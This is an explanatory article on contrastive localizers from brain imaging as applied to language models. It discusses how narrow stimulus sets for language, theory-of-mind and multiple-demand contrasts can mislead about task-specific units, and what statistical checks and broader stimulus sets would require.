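# Narrow stimulus sets in contrastive localizers: how they mislead about task-specific units in neural networks, and what broader sets need to capture

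## What is a contrastive localizer, and what is it supposed to find?

A contrastive localizer is a procedure for finding the parts of a brain or artificial neural network that respond more strongly to one kind of task than to another. A researcher presents a target set of stimuli that engages some capability, such as understanding sentences or reasoning about what other people believe. The researcher also presents a control set, which should match the target set in other respects without engaging that capability. The researcher then labels the parts whose responses differ most between the two sets by that capability, for example as "language regions" in a brain or "theory-of-mind units" in a network.

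Neuroscientists developed contrastive localizers for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen across small cubes of brain tissue, or voxels. Several groups have since applied them to large language models, often with the same stimuli that people read in the scanner. Localizers are attractive because a language model's internal activity consists of a very large number of unlabeled values, and a localizer produces a short list of candidates with little effort. How far anyone can trust that list depends on the stimuli and on the claim it is used to support.

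### What counts as a unit

A transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. The list passes through a stack of blocks, and each block updates it with information from earlier tokens. In most localizer studies, a unit is one position in that list at the output of one block.

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) adapts three brain localizers to language models and gives the number of units in Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion parameters. The model has 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per list, so it has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. One percent of them is 1,310 units. Units differ from parameters in that their values change from token to token, while parameters stay fixed after training.

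Each position in the list counts as 32 units, one per block. Blocks mostly add to the list rather than rewrite it, so a value that enters early can persist through many blocks. The 131,072 units are therefore far from independent.

### Three localizers from brain research

The exact location of a functional region varies from person to person. In *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010) scanned 25 people as they read sentences and strings of non-words. Even at the two voxels with the most agreement, only 18 of the 25 people responded significantly more strongly to sentences than to non-words. Within the language areas, the pattern of response correlated at about 0.52 between two halves of one person's data, and at about 0.10 between different people.

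Averaging over people therefore blurs neighbouring regions together. It can even make two tasks appear to share a region when every individual uses separate regions for them, as *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex* (Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher, 2013) points out. Researchers avoid this by defining the region by its function in each person. Each participant completes a short localizer scan, the researcher marks the voxels that pass the contrast in that participant, and the main experiment measures those voxels.

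Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, require a usable contrast to isolate a mental process, produce robust and repeatable activation in single participants, and pick out similar places across people. They search only broad zones of cortex where earlier participants showed the effect, and they select the 10% of voxels with the highest t-values in each zone. Language models have no close equivalent to matching locations across people, because the 2,000th unit of block 10 in one model has no natural counterpart in a separately trained model.

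The language localizer contrasts sentences with strings of pronounceable non-words. One pair from the 2010 study is THE DOG CHASED THE CAT ALL DAY LONG and CRON DACTOR DID MAMP FAMBED BLALK THE MALVITE. A person reading either one sees letters and sounds them out, but the non-words, unlike the sentence, have almost no meanings to look up and nothing to combine. Subtracting the response to the non-words from the response to the sentences should therefore cancel the seeing and sounding out, and leave comprehension.

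Fedorenko and colleagues considered whether the regions responded more to sentences simply because sentences are more interesting. In a second experiment, they asked participants to remember the items for a test. Non-words are harder to remember, so any effect of attention should now have favoured them, but the activation maps looked much the same. A third experiment showed that the regions also responded more to sentences than to non-words when people heard them.

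The second localizer targets theory of mind (ToM), the ability to reason about what others believe, want, know or feel. Its target stories describe a person with an outdated belief, and its control stories describe an outdated photograph or map. In a target story from *The neural basis of theory of mind*, Barbara leaves her high heels under her dress and goes shopping. While she is out, her sister borrows the shoes and later puts them under the bed. In a control story from the same paper, old museum maps show a group of islands, but erosion has since left only the three largest.

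Both stories require the reader to keep track of an outdated version of the world, but only in the first is that version someone's belief. The control stories use photographs and maps because a comparison with ordinary stories would not separate thinking about a belief from keeping track of an outdated version of the world. *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample* adds that the stories in the two conditions match in length. The standard version, as Jacoby, Bruneau and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Localizing Pain Matrix and Theory of Mind networks*, has ten stories of each kind, each followed by a true/false question, and takes about nine minutes. Jacoby and colleagues call localizers in general "a relatively blunt tool" because localizers identify large regions that take part in many aspects of a task.

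The third localizer targets the multiple demand (MD) network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that respond more strongly as tasks of many kinds get harder. It compares responses to hard and easy problems of the same type. In the 2013 study, a hard arithmetic trial starts at 21, adds 7, then 8, then 6, and offers 44 and 42 as answers. An easy trial uses sums with small results, such as 4 + 2. This localizer differs from the other two because the easy problems also engage the network, so the contrast measures how much more the hard problems engage it.

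One such contrast cannot show that a region is general. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher located regions with one task and then measured them in six others, which covered arithmetic, verbal and spatial memory, and suppressing a tempting wrong response. Most of the regions responded more to the hard version in at least six of the seven tasks.

The first step used the sentence and non-word reading task with a memory test, but with the contrast reversed. Memorizing non-words is harder than memorizing sentences, so voxels that respond more to non-words belong to the MD network, while voxels that respond more to sentences belong to the language network. The same stimuli can thus locate two networks. The t-values don't show what the stimuli demand, so researchers have to argue for the name they give each network.

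### The procedure on a language model

To localize units in a language model, the researcher feeds it every stimulus in both sets and records every unit's value. AlKhamissi and colleagues used all 240 sentences and 240 non-word strings from the brain studies, where a participant typically sees 48 of each. For ToM they used the original ten belief stories and ten photograph stories, including the instructions written for participants in the scanner. For the MD network they wrote 100 hard and 100 easy arithmetic problems. The hard ones add or subtract two numbers between 100 and 200 (151 + 192), and the easy ones use numbers between 1 and 20 (7 + 15).

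Each unit has a value at every token of a stimulus, so the researcher next has to reduce these to one number per unit and stimulus. One option is to take the value at the last token, which can depend on all the text before it. The other is to average over all tokens, which gives the instructions and the characters' names the same weight as the decisive sentence. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the last token for language and the average for ToM and MD. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), which looks for units that respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, uses the absolute value at the last token, so a strongly negative value counts as strong activity.

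Each unit now has one group of numbers for the target set and another for the control set. Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages that does not assume equal variability in the two groups, turns these into a score:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_T - \bar{x}_C}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_T^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{s_C^2}{n_C}}}$$

The numerator is the unit's average over the target stimuli minus its average over the control stimuli. In the denominator, $s_T^2$ and $s_C^2$ are the variances of the unit's values within the target and control sets, and $n_T$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of stimuli in those sets. A large positive t means the unit is reliably more active on the target set.

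A unit's t-statistic depends on how consistent the difference between the two sets is, as well as how large it is. Suppose each set has ten stimuli. If one unit's averages differ by 0.4 and its values have a standard deviation of 0.4 within each set, its t is about 2.2. If a second unit's averages differ by only 0.1 but its standard deviation is 0.05, its t is about 4.5. The second unit ranks higher even though its difference is a quarter the size, and that steady difference may come from anything that consistently separates the two sets.

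The researcher then ranks all units by t and keeps a fixed share from the top, usually 1%. At 1%, this rule always returns 1,310 units from Llama-3-8B, whether or not the model contains any task-specific units. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) instead keeps only units whose difference is statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. It also tries a stricter conjunction, which keeps a unit only if it passes several contrasts.

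The procedure so far closely follows the brain version, but the last step has no equivalent in an ordinary scanning study. The researcher sets the selected units to zero while the model runs, which is called ablation (or lesioning, by analogy with brain damage), and measures how far the model's score on a test of the capability falls.

Zeroing any 1,310 units might do some harm, so a drop by itself proves little. The researcher therefore repeats the ablation with the same number of randomly chosen units. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew three random sets per model from the units they had not selected. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen and added a comparison with the bottom 1%, the units with the lowest t. By the formula, the lowest values of t are large negative ones, so these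 units are the ones that most reliably respond more to the control set. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least involved in the task, but units that respond equally to both sets lie in the middle of the ranking.

### Three claims in one label

Calling something a "ToM unit" suggests that it responds differently to ToM stimuli (it is selective), that the model's performance on ToM tasks depends on it (it is causal), and that it serves ToM and not other tasks (it is specific). Different steps address each of these claims, and brain research uses different kinds of evidence for them.

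| Claim | Evidence in a language model | Evidence in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | Welch's t for target against control stimuli | The fMRI contrast |
| Causal | Ablation of the selected units, against random units, on the target task | Loss of the ability after damage to the region |
| Specific | The same ablation on other tasks, and ablation of other units on this task | Other abilities intact in the same patients |

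A high rank isn't enough to show that a unit is selective. The researcher chose the top 1% for their high t-values on the localizer's stimuli, so only fresh stimuli can show that the difference is real. Fedorenko and colleagues held back part of each person's scan to check this in 2010, and AlKhamissi and colleagues tested their language units on new sentences and non-words.

A selective unit may not be causal, because a network can carry information in a unit that no later block uses. The brain seems to have similar cases. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the language network responds to a non-verbal task that people can do without it. A localizer can also miss units that the model needs. Suppose some units track where each object is, and the model needs them equally for belief stories and photograph stories. Their t-values would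 be close to zero, so the localizer would not select them, but ablating them would still ruin the model's performance on ToM questions.

A causal result does not establish specificity either. The comparison with random units shows that not every loss of the same size does equal damage, but the selected units may still do something that every task depends on. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge this about their own language units. A language model without them cannot make sense of its input, so it fails at every task, since every task reaches it in words. By contrast, they note that people with damage confined to the language areas largely keep their arithmetic, general reasoning and theory of mind.

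A proper test of specificity needs at least two capabilities and two sets of units. Ablating the first set should hurt the first capability more than the second, and ablating the second set should do the reverse. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested for it in 17 models with Chinese and English, although it selected neurons by a gradient-based estimate of their importance rather than a t-test. Ablating Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but only 5 showed the full double dissociation. A single statistical test combining the two effects found that ablation hurt the targeted language more in every model, so some specialization seems to exist. The measure of importance affected how clean that specialization looked, and for which language.

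In the first ToM and MD experiments on language models, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested their ToM units on one set of questions about where a character thinks an object is. They compared questions in which the character had missed the object's move with questions in which the character had seen it. For the MD units, they compared harder and easier mathematics problems. The ToM comparison helps to separate belief reasoning from reading a story, but neither comparison can separate ToM from mathematics. Doing that requires ablating the units that the arithmetic localizer selects and giving the model ToM questions, a test that Jamaa and colleagues added.

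## What happened when small localizers from brain research were tried on language models?

AlKhamissi and colleagues tried three localizers on ten language models. With the language localizer, they found units that all ten models depended on. With the theory of mind (ToM) and multiple demand (MD) localizers, they found specialized units in only four and three models, respectively. Jamaa and colleagues then kept the ToM and arithmetic stimuli, added larger models and more tests, and found that ablating the selected units did not do significantly more damage than ablating random ones.

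### The language localizer

In the language experiment, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested ten models with up to 13 billion parameters on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. SyntaxGym and BLiMP mostly test grammar, and GLUE tests broader understanding, such as whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. For each question, they counted the candidate answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice.

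They ablated between 0.125% and 1% of each model's units. The smallest share is 163 units in Llama-3.1-8B and 46 in Gemma-2B. At that share, Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, was 0.8 for language units, conventionally considered large, and 0.1 for random units. Averaged over the ten models and three benchmarks, the published scores fall from 73.3 to 61.0 without the language units, and to 73.1 without the same number of random units. When 1% of units are ablated, the scores fall to 44.8 without the language units and 70.9 without the random ones.

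The effect varied a lot between models. Gemma-2B lost 24 points with its 46 language units ablated, while Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 2 points at the same percentage and lost 21 only at the full 1%. At 1%, several models scored close to chance. In BLiMP, the model picks the better of two sentences, so guessing gives 50%, and Gemma-2B and Llama-2-13B both scored between 51% and 52%. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B without its language units continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With random units ablated, it completed the sentence normally.

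AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested the language units on new material. As in the brain, the units responded most strongly to ordinary sentences. They also responded more to natural language than to equations, computer code or random characters, so the pattern was not limited to the 480 items used to select them. The researchers did not run a comparable check on the ToM and MD units.

### Theory of mind and mathematics

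For ToM and MD, AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the top 1% of units in each of ten instruction-tuned models. They tested ToM with ToMi, a benchmark of short computer-generated stories in which someone moves an object. In 231 questions, a character missed the move and has a false belief about the object's location, and in another 389, the character saw the move and has a true belief. Each question offers two answers.

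They looked for models whose scores on false-belief questions fell more when their ToM units were removed than when random units were removed. The table gives the results in percentage points, calculated from AlKhamissi and colleagues' published scores. The figures for random units are averages over three draws.

| Model | False-belief score before ablation | Change on false belief: ToM units | Change on false belief: random units | Change on true belief: ToM units | Change on true belief: random units |
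|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | −16 | −4 | 0 | −7 |
| Mistral-7B | 79% | −15 | −10 | −4 | +3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 64% | −14 | −4 | +2 | −10 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 79% | −16 | −6 | +1 | −2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 51% | −33 | −33 | +12 | +11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82% | −5 | −35 | −3 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | −4 | −5 | +3 | +5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24% | −3 | +9 | 0 | −11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 0 | +7 | −1 | −7 |
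| Falcon-7B | 50% | 0 | +2 | −1 | +2 |

Results from the first four models roughly fit the idea that the localized units serve belief reasoning. Ablating these units lowered false-belief scores by 14 to 16 points, compared with 4 to 10 for random units, and changed true-belief scores little. The gap persisted when the researchers ablated 2% of units. Mistral-7B's false-belief score then fell to 40%, compared with 67% after ablating random units.

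The other six models don't fit this pattern. Qwen2.5-3B lost 35 points when random units were ablated but only 5 when its ToM units were. Phi-3.5-mini lost 33 points either way. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 10% of the false-belief questions correctly before any ablation, so its score had little room to fall. Across all ten models and both kinds of question, the average score fell from 64.9% to 60.0% without the ToM units and to 60.1% without random units.

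Phi-3.5-mini also shows why the false-belief score can mislead on its own. A model that always names the object's current location gets every true-belief question right and every false-belief question wrong. Phi-3.5-mini moved closer to this pattern after ablation, with its false-belief score falling from 51% to 18% and its true-belief score rising from 86% to 98%. The ablation may have made it more likely to name the current location without removing an ability to track beliefs. This explanation fits the four successful models less well, because their true-belief scores hardly rose.

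The test for MD units was MATH, a benchmark of 4,914 mathematics questions at five difficulty levels, here with four answer options. The three models with apparently specialized units, Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-2-13B and Gemma-1.1-7B, lost about 8, 4 and 4 percentage points when their MD units were ablated, and at most about 1 point when random units were ablated instead. Across all ten models, the average score was 34.3% with MD units ablated and 35.7% with random units ablated. Phi-3.5-mini alone accounts for about two thirds of that gap.

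AlKhamissi and colleagues had predicted that the damage would grow with difficulty, since the MD network in the brain is more active on harder problems. They report this pattern in the three models, but the published scores support only the weaker claim that all three did worse on the hardest questions without their MD units than without random units. The loss did not grow steadily with difficulty in any of them, and in Phi-3.5-mini it shrank from 14 points at the easiest level to 5 at the hardest. It may have shrunk partly because Phi-3.5-mini had little room to fall on the hardest questions, where it started at 32% and guessing gives 25%. Falcon-7B scored 25% on the whole benchmark before any ablation, so its result is not evidence for or against specialization.

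On their project page, AlKhamissi and colleagues call the ToM and MD results "mixed". EPFL, the Swiss institute where part of the group works, described the findings less carefully in *New preprint* (2025), a notice announcing that the researchers analyzed 18 models and found units mirroring all three brain networks. Eighteen is the total across all the experiments, and the researchers ran the ToM and MD tests on only ten of those models.

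### The inherited stimuli

AlKhamissi and colleagues list their stimuli as a limitation of the study. Because they took their localizers from neuroscience, they inherited the limits of its traditional stimulus sets, and they leave "more targeted and robust localizers" to future work. The theory of mind units were scattered across the blocks of each model, while the language and multiple demand units clustered. They suggest that this may be because there were few theory of mind stories.

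The results only partly track the size of the stimulus sets. The language localizer had 240 stimuli per condition and worked in every model, while the ToM localizer had ten and worked in a minority of models. But the MD localizer had 100 and did no better than the ToM localizer. Besides having more stimuli, the language experiment used a partly different group of models and took each unit's value at the last token instead of averaging over the text. The most important difference is that damage to language shows up in every task, so it is much easier to detect than damage to one kind of reasoning.

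AlKhamissi and colleagues also note that they tested no model above 13 billion parameters and used only one benchmark each for ToM and MD. A failure on ToMi, the ToM benchmark, could therefore be specific to that benchmark.

### A larger test with the same stimuli

Jamaa and colleagues removed several of these limits. They tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models had between 3 and 90 billion parameters. They used three benchmarks for each capability instead of one.

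| Benchmark | Localizer under test | Material | Questions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | ToM | Short computer-generated stories about a moved object | 231 | 11 |
| OpenToM | ToM | Longer stories, with characters who have personalities and intentions | 686 | 11 |
| FanToM | ToM | Conversations that characters join and leave | 642 | 11 |
| MATH | MD | Written mathematics questions | 4,914 | 11 |
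| MathVista | MD | Mathematics questions about images | 540 | 5 |
| MMStar | MD | Questions about images, including perception and science as well as mathematics | 1,500 | 5 |

The stimuli were the same as in the brain research. The multiple-demand (MD) set is ten times the size of the theory-of-mind (ToM) set, but it has very little breadth, because a hundred sums built on one template cover hardly more of what the MD network does than ten would. Both sets also differ from their controls in more than the intended capability. For example, the hard problems contain larger numbers than the easy ones.

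Jamaa and colleagues compared the top 1% of units with both the bottom 1% and random selections. They also changed the scoring so that the model had to write the letter of its chosen answer, which made scores depend on following the answer format as well as on knowing the answer. For ToMi they kept only the false-belief questions, so their scores can't be used to tell whether an ablation made a model favor one location over the other.

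Jamaa and colleagues then used paired t-tests to compare each model's drop in accuracy after ablating the top units with its drop after ablating random or bottom units. Ablating the top units did not produce a significantly larger drop than the controls across the benchmarks. The paper shows the changes in accuracy as bar charts and gives no effect sizes in the text, so readers can't tell from the text whether ablating the top units did slightly more damage than the controls or no more.

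How much weight this null result can bear depends on the number of models. For a paired t-test,

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference between the two conditions, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models, and $n$ is the number of models. With five models, the average difference must exceed about 1.24 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. With eleven, about 0.67 is enough. The two image benchmarks could therefore have missed even a fairly large effect. The four text benchmarks are better evidence, though they could still have missed a modest one.

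An average over models can also hide a few in which the localizer works. Only four models appear in the ToM and MD experiments of both studies: Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. AlKhamissi and colleagues found apparently specialized ToM units in four models and MD units in three, but the larger study tested only one model from each group, Llama-3.1-8B for ToM and Phi-3.5-mini for MD. It therefore doesn't show that the earlier successes were flukes, but it does make it unlikely that these localizers reliably find important units in a typical model.

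Ablating the bottom units hurt performance on MATH significantly more than ablating either the top or the random units. Jamaa and colleagues had expected the bottom units to matter least, although these units reliably prefer easy arithmetic, and setting any unit to zero can do damage unrelated to its normal role. Even so, the units that responded most to hard arithmetic mattered less for mathematics than the units with the opposite preference, so a researcher who labeled them "mathematics units" would have chosen the less important set.

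### What a double dissociation would require

In their cross-task test, Jamaa and colleagues found that models lost more accuracy on all three ToM benchmarks without the MD units than without the ToM units. The abstract more cautiously reports that this "often" happened, and results varied between individual models.

This test covers half of a double dissociation. Write $D(u, b)$ for the accuracy that a model loses on benchmark $b$ after the ablation of units $u$. A double dissociation between ToM and mathematics then requires two things:

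$$D(\text{ToM units}, \text{ToM}) > D(\text{MD units}, \text{ToM})$$

$$D(\text{MD units}, \text{mathematics}) > D(\text{ToM units}, \text{mathematics})$$

Both inequalities compare two sets of units on the same benchmark. The damage from one set of units is hard to compare across two benchmarks because their chance levels can differ. Guessing gives 50% on the two-option ToM questions and 25% on MATH, so the two scores can fall by different amounts before they reach chance.

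Both inequalities are needed because some units matter more than others for everything a model does. Suppose that ablating the MD units lowers scores by 12 points on both the mathematics and ToM benchmarks, while ablating the ToM units lowers them by 4 points on both. A researcher who looked only at mathematics would conclude that the MD units specialize in it, even though they are more important overall. A difference in overall importance cannot satisfy both inequalities, since ablating the more important set would do more damage on both benchmarks.

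Jamaa and colleagues report no mathematics scores for models without their ToM units, so the second inequality is untested. But the first inequality fails, which is enough to rule out a double dissociation for these two sets of units, at least on average.

The missing comparison on mathematics would still help explain the failure. If ablating the ToM units also did less damage on mathematics than ablating the MD units, the MD units would probably matter more in general. If it did more damage, each localizer would have selected the units that matter more for the other one's task. That result would be much odder and would suggest that the contrasts track something quite different from their labels.

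Some damage to ToM from ablating the MD units would not be surprising. In the brain, the MD network responds to many kinds of demanding tasks, and following a long story about who knows what is demanding. If the units behaved like the brain networks, ablating the MD units might hurt both capabilities, while ablating the ToM units would mainly hurt ToM. The results for the ToM units fit this pattern less well, because ablating them did less damage to ToM than ablating the MD units, and not significantly more than ablating random ones. Jamaa and colleagues report no comparison between MD and random units on the ToM benchmarks, so it isn't clear that the MD units matter more than random ones either.

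### The proposal to broaden the stimulus sets

Because of these failures, Jamaa and colleagues propose broader stimulus sets. For the MD localizer, they would add multiplication and division, as well as logic puzzles and memory tasks, which engage the same network in the brain.

For theory of mind (ToM), the proposal is to add a second contrast, from a 2012 brain study by Bruneau, Pluta and Saxe. It compares 48 stories about people in physical or emotional pain with 48 versions of the same stories without the pain. A researcher would then keep only the units that both the belief contrast and the pain contrast select. The idea is that a unit that responds to some quirk of the ten belief stories is unlikely to respond to the pain stories too, so the remaining units should have more to do with thinking about other people's minds.

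Each unit in their study is a value at the output of a whole block, but they also suspect that complex reasoning may depend on intermediate values inside the blocks. If so, better stimuli would still miss those values, because the localizer selects only from block outputs.

Jamaa and colleagues tested neither idea. They write in their abstract that the findings "highlight the need for broader stimulus sets", but every experiment in the paper used the original sets, so it is still a hypothesis that the localizers failed because the sets were too narrow. A researcher could test this by selecting units with a narrow set and with a broad set in the same models, then checking whether ablating the broad-set units damages the target capability more and other capabilities less.

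## How much can ten stories per condition say about a hundred thousand units?

The ToM localizer that Jamaa and colleagues want to broaden has few stories, and those stories closely resemble one another. Additional stories of any kind would help with the small number, but only stories that differ from the old ones in the right ways would help with the similarity.

### What noise alone would select

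Suppose that no unit in Llama-3-8B responds differently to belief stories and photograph stories in general. Individual stories still vary, so each of the 131,072 units will have a slightly different average over any ten belief stories than over any ten photograph stories. The top-1% rule will still return 1,310 units. If the units' values are roughly normally distributed, 1% of the t-values will exceed about 2.55 by chance.

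That threshold corresponds to a large apparent difference. When both sets have $n$ stimuli and vary about equally, the difference between their averages, in standard deviations, is

$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For t = 2.55 and n = 10, d is 1.14, which is above the 0.8 conventionally considered large. A network with no selective units would therefore yield 1,310 units that all seem to respond much more strongly to belief stories. On average, one of them would have a t above 5.9, a difference of 2.6 standard deviations.

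A significance threshold alone doesn't solve the problem. Without a correction for the number of tests, about 6,550 units pass at the 5% level by chance, half of them with higher activity on the belief stories. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, requires a t of about 7.8 with ten stories per set. That is a difference of 3.5 standard deviations, and few real effects are that large. With a hundred stimuli per set, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations is enough. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a milder correction, for the false discovery rate, when they measured how selective each block was for language, but they selected units by rank.

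These counts are expected values and don't show how much the actual count could vary. If the units were independent, the number passing at 5% would rarely differ from 6,550 by more than 160. But the activations of units in a transformer tend to be correlated, so one accidental difference between the two sets can push thousands of units over the threshold at once, while another pair of sets might push very few. A count of 8,000 would therefore not be evidence of real selectivity.

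More stimuli do help against noise. Suppose 1% of the units really respond more to belief stories, by 0.8 standard deviations, and the rest show no real difference. With ten stories per set, only about 290 of the 1,310 selected units would be genuine. Using a hundred stories per set would raise that number to about 1,280.

### Resampling the stimuli and randomizing the network

A researcher can also measure how unstable a list is by resampling the stimuli. To bootstrap, they draw a new set of the same size from the original stimuli, with repeats allowed, and run the selection again. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this 100 times for circuit discovery, which looks for the connections inside a network that matter most for a behavior. They measured the overlap between two sets of connections with the Jaccard index, the number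 of connections in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

The index averaged 0.56 across three small language models and three simple tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. At that value, two lists of equal length share about 72% of their members. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8, or about 89% shared, for calling a circuit stable.

Their figures come from gradient-based importance scores, so they don't carry over directly to t-tests. Part of the instability also comes from the estimation method, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that an improved method substantially reduces the variation between samples. A change in the list also doesn't always mean that the mechanism has changed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that different inputs can produce circuits with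 different structures that implement the same computation. That finding is less reassuring for a localizer, because the list is its only output.

The same procedure would be easy to run on the ToM localizer. A bootstrap sample of ten stories contains on average only about 6.5 distinct stories, so the test would quickly show whether the selected units depend on one or two stories. It could not show how the units respond to kinds of story missing from the set.

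Another check keeps the stimuli and randomizes the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Without correction for multiple tests, some voxels seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an early language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activity over each sentence's tokens, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did with their ToM stories. Some components of the averaged activity correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative (p < 0.05), even though the network had learned nothing.

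Correcting for multiple tests should remove those correlations. Effects that are well above chance but no larger than in a randomized network are a bigger problem, so the paper recommends repeating the analysis on the same architecture with random weights.

For a ToM localizer, this baseline could account for differences in wording as well as noise. A randomized network cannot reason about beliefs, but its units may respond differently to the two kinds of story just because the words differ. The localizer gives evidence of something the model learned only if the trained model's highest t-values exceed the randomized network's. Even then, the model may have learned some difference between the two kinds of story other than beliefs.

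### Size without breadth

Now suppose a unit has nothing to do with ToM but responds to a surface feature that is more common in the target set, so its average response is 0.5 standard deviations higher there. Its expected t is roughly $0.5\sqrt{n/2}$, which grows with the size of the set.

| Stimuli per set | t that 1% of noise units exceed | Matching difference, in standard deviations | Expected t of the confounded unit |
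|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.55 | 1.14 | 1.1 |
| 48 | 2.37 | 0.48 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 0.33 | 3.5 |
| 240 | 2.33 | 0.21 | 5.5 |

The unit has about a 10% chance of exceeding the noise threshold with ten stimuli per set and about an 88% chance with a hundred of the same kind, where a t of 3.5 would look like strong evidence. The larger set gives a more precise estimate of the difference but doesn't identify its cause, so adding more items of the same kind makes a confounded unit look more like a task-specific one.

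The MD localizer has this problem. Adding another thousand sums of the same kind would measure each unit's response to such sums very precisely, but would give no information about its response to division or logic puzzles.

A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Call each form of problem a template, and let a unit's true hard-minus-easy difference vary between templates with variance $\tau^2$. Within a template, its values vary between problems with variance $\sigma^2$. If the set has $k$ templates, with $m$ hard and $m$ easy problems in each, the variance of the average difference $\bar{d}$ is

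$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{km}$$

For example, if $\sigma = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the standard error (the square root of this variance) is 0.52 with one template and 100 problems of each difficulty. An ordinary t-test would give 0.14 because it doesn't account for variation between templates. Using 10,000 problems of each difficulty with that one template would only reduce the true standard error to 0.50, while spreading the original 200 problems over ten templates would reduce it to 0.21.

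The ten belief stories have different plots, so they are more varied than a hundred sums. But they are all about an outdated or mistaken belief, and another ninety stories of that kind would have the same limitation.

### From these stimuli to new ones

The psycholinguist Herbert Clark described a version of this problem in 1973. Researchers would test a few nouns and verbs and draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general, although their statistics applied only to the words they had used. The error became known as the fixed-effect fallacy, because the analysis treats the stimuli as a fixed list instead of a sample from a larger population.

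Brain imaging studies often have the same problem. The standard analysis compares the average difference between two conditions with how much that difference varies from person to person. If the result is significant, other people who see the same stimuli will probably show the difference too. But even the people tested might not show it with other stimuli.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reanalyzed scans of 111 people who had looked at ten angry faces, ten fearful faces and three simple shapes. In the standard analysis, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded more to faces than to shapes with a z of 26, and more to angry than to fearful faces with a z of 3.3. (A z-score, like a t-value, divides a difference by its uncertainty.) When they also allowed for variation between individual faces and shapes, these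 values fell to 2.8 and 0.7. The estimated responses stayed about the same, but with so few stimuli they were much less certain.

In simulations, a test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate had an actual rate as high as 65%. Adding participants raised the actual rate, while adding stimuli lowered it. In another dataset, each person solved arithmetic problems from a pool of over 7,000, and modeling the problems as a sample lowered z by only 4% on average. The drop was 45% for spoken stories, where nearly everyone heard the same six. *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies* similarly reports that when eight films were modeled as a sample, a few brain regions showed consistent effects, but most effects were specific to particular films.

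A localizer on a language model avoids the simplest form of the fallacy. The model is the only participant, and Welch's t-test compares the difference between conditions with the variation between stimuli, so a significant result can generalize to new stimuli from the same population.

For the MD localizer, that population is addition and subtraction problems with numbers in the same ranges. For the ToM localizer, it is harder to define because researchers wrote the stories by hand. Labels such as "multiple demand units" and "ToM units" imply much wider populations. Using one way of posing a problem to represent all the others therefore repeats the fallacy at the level of templates.

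### Testing on stimuli that did not select the units

Selected units need to be tested on held-out stimuli, which played no part in the selection, especially when the stimulus set is small. In the earlier example, 1% of units are genuine, with a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. With ten stories per set, every selected unit shows a difference of at least about 1.2 on those stories. On new stories of the same kind, the average difference across the selected units would be only about 0.18, because most of them have no real preference.

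Ten stories per condition leave few to hold out for testing. If the researcher selects units with five stories of each kind and tests them on the other five, 1% of noise units will show a difference above 1.83 standard deviations in the selection data, compared with 1.14 when all ten are used. Cross-validation, which repeats the selection with a different part held out each time, uses the stories more efficiently. Writing more stories would be better still, since a language model can process hundreds of them without scanner time.

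The choice of what to hold out determines which errors the test can detect. If a researcher splits the arithmetic problems at random, both halves will share a template, and a unit that responds only to the size of the numbers will pass in both. To find out whether the unit responds to difficulty more generally, the researcher has to hold out whole templates, for example by selecting units with arithmetic and testing them on hard and easy memory tasks. For ToM, the researcher could hold out a whole type of story, such as stories about what people want.

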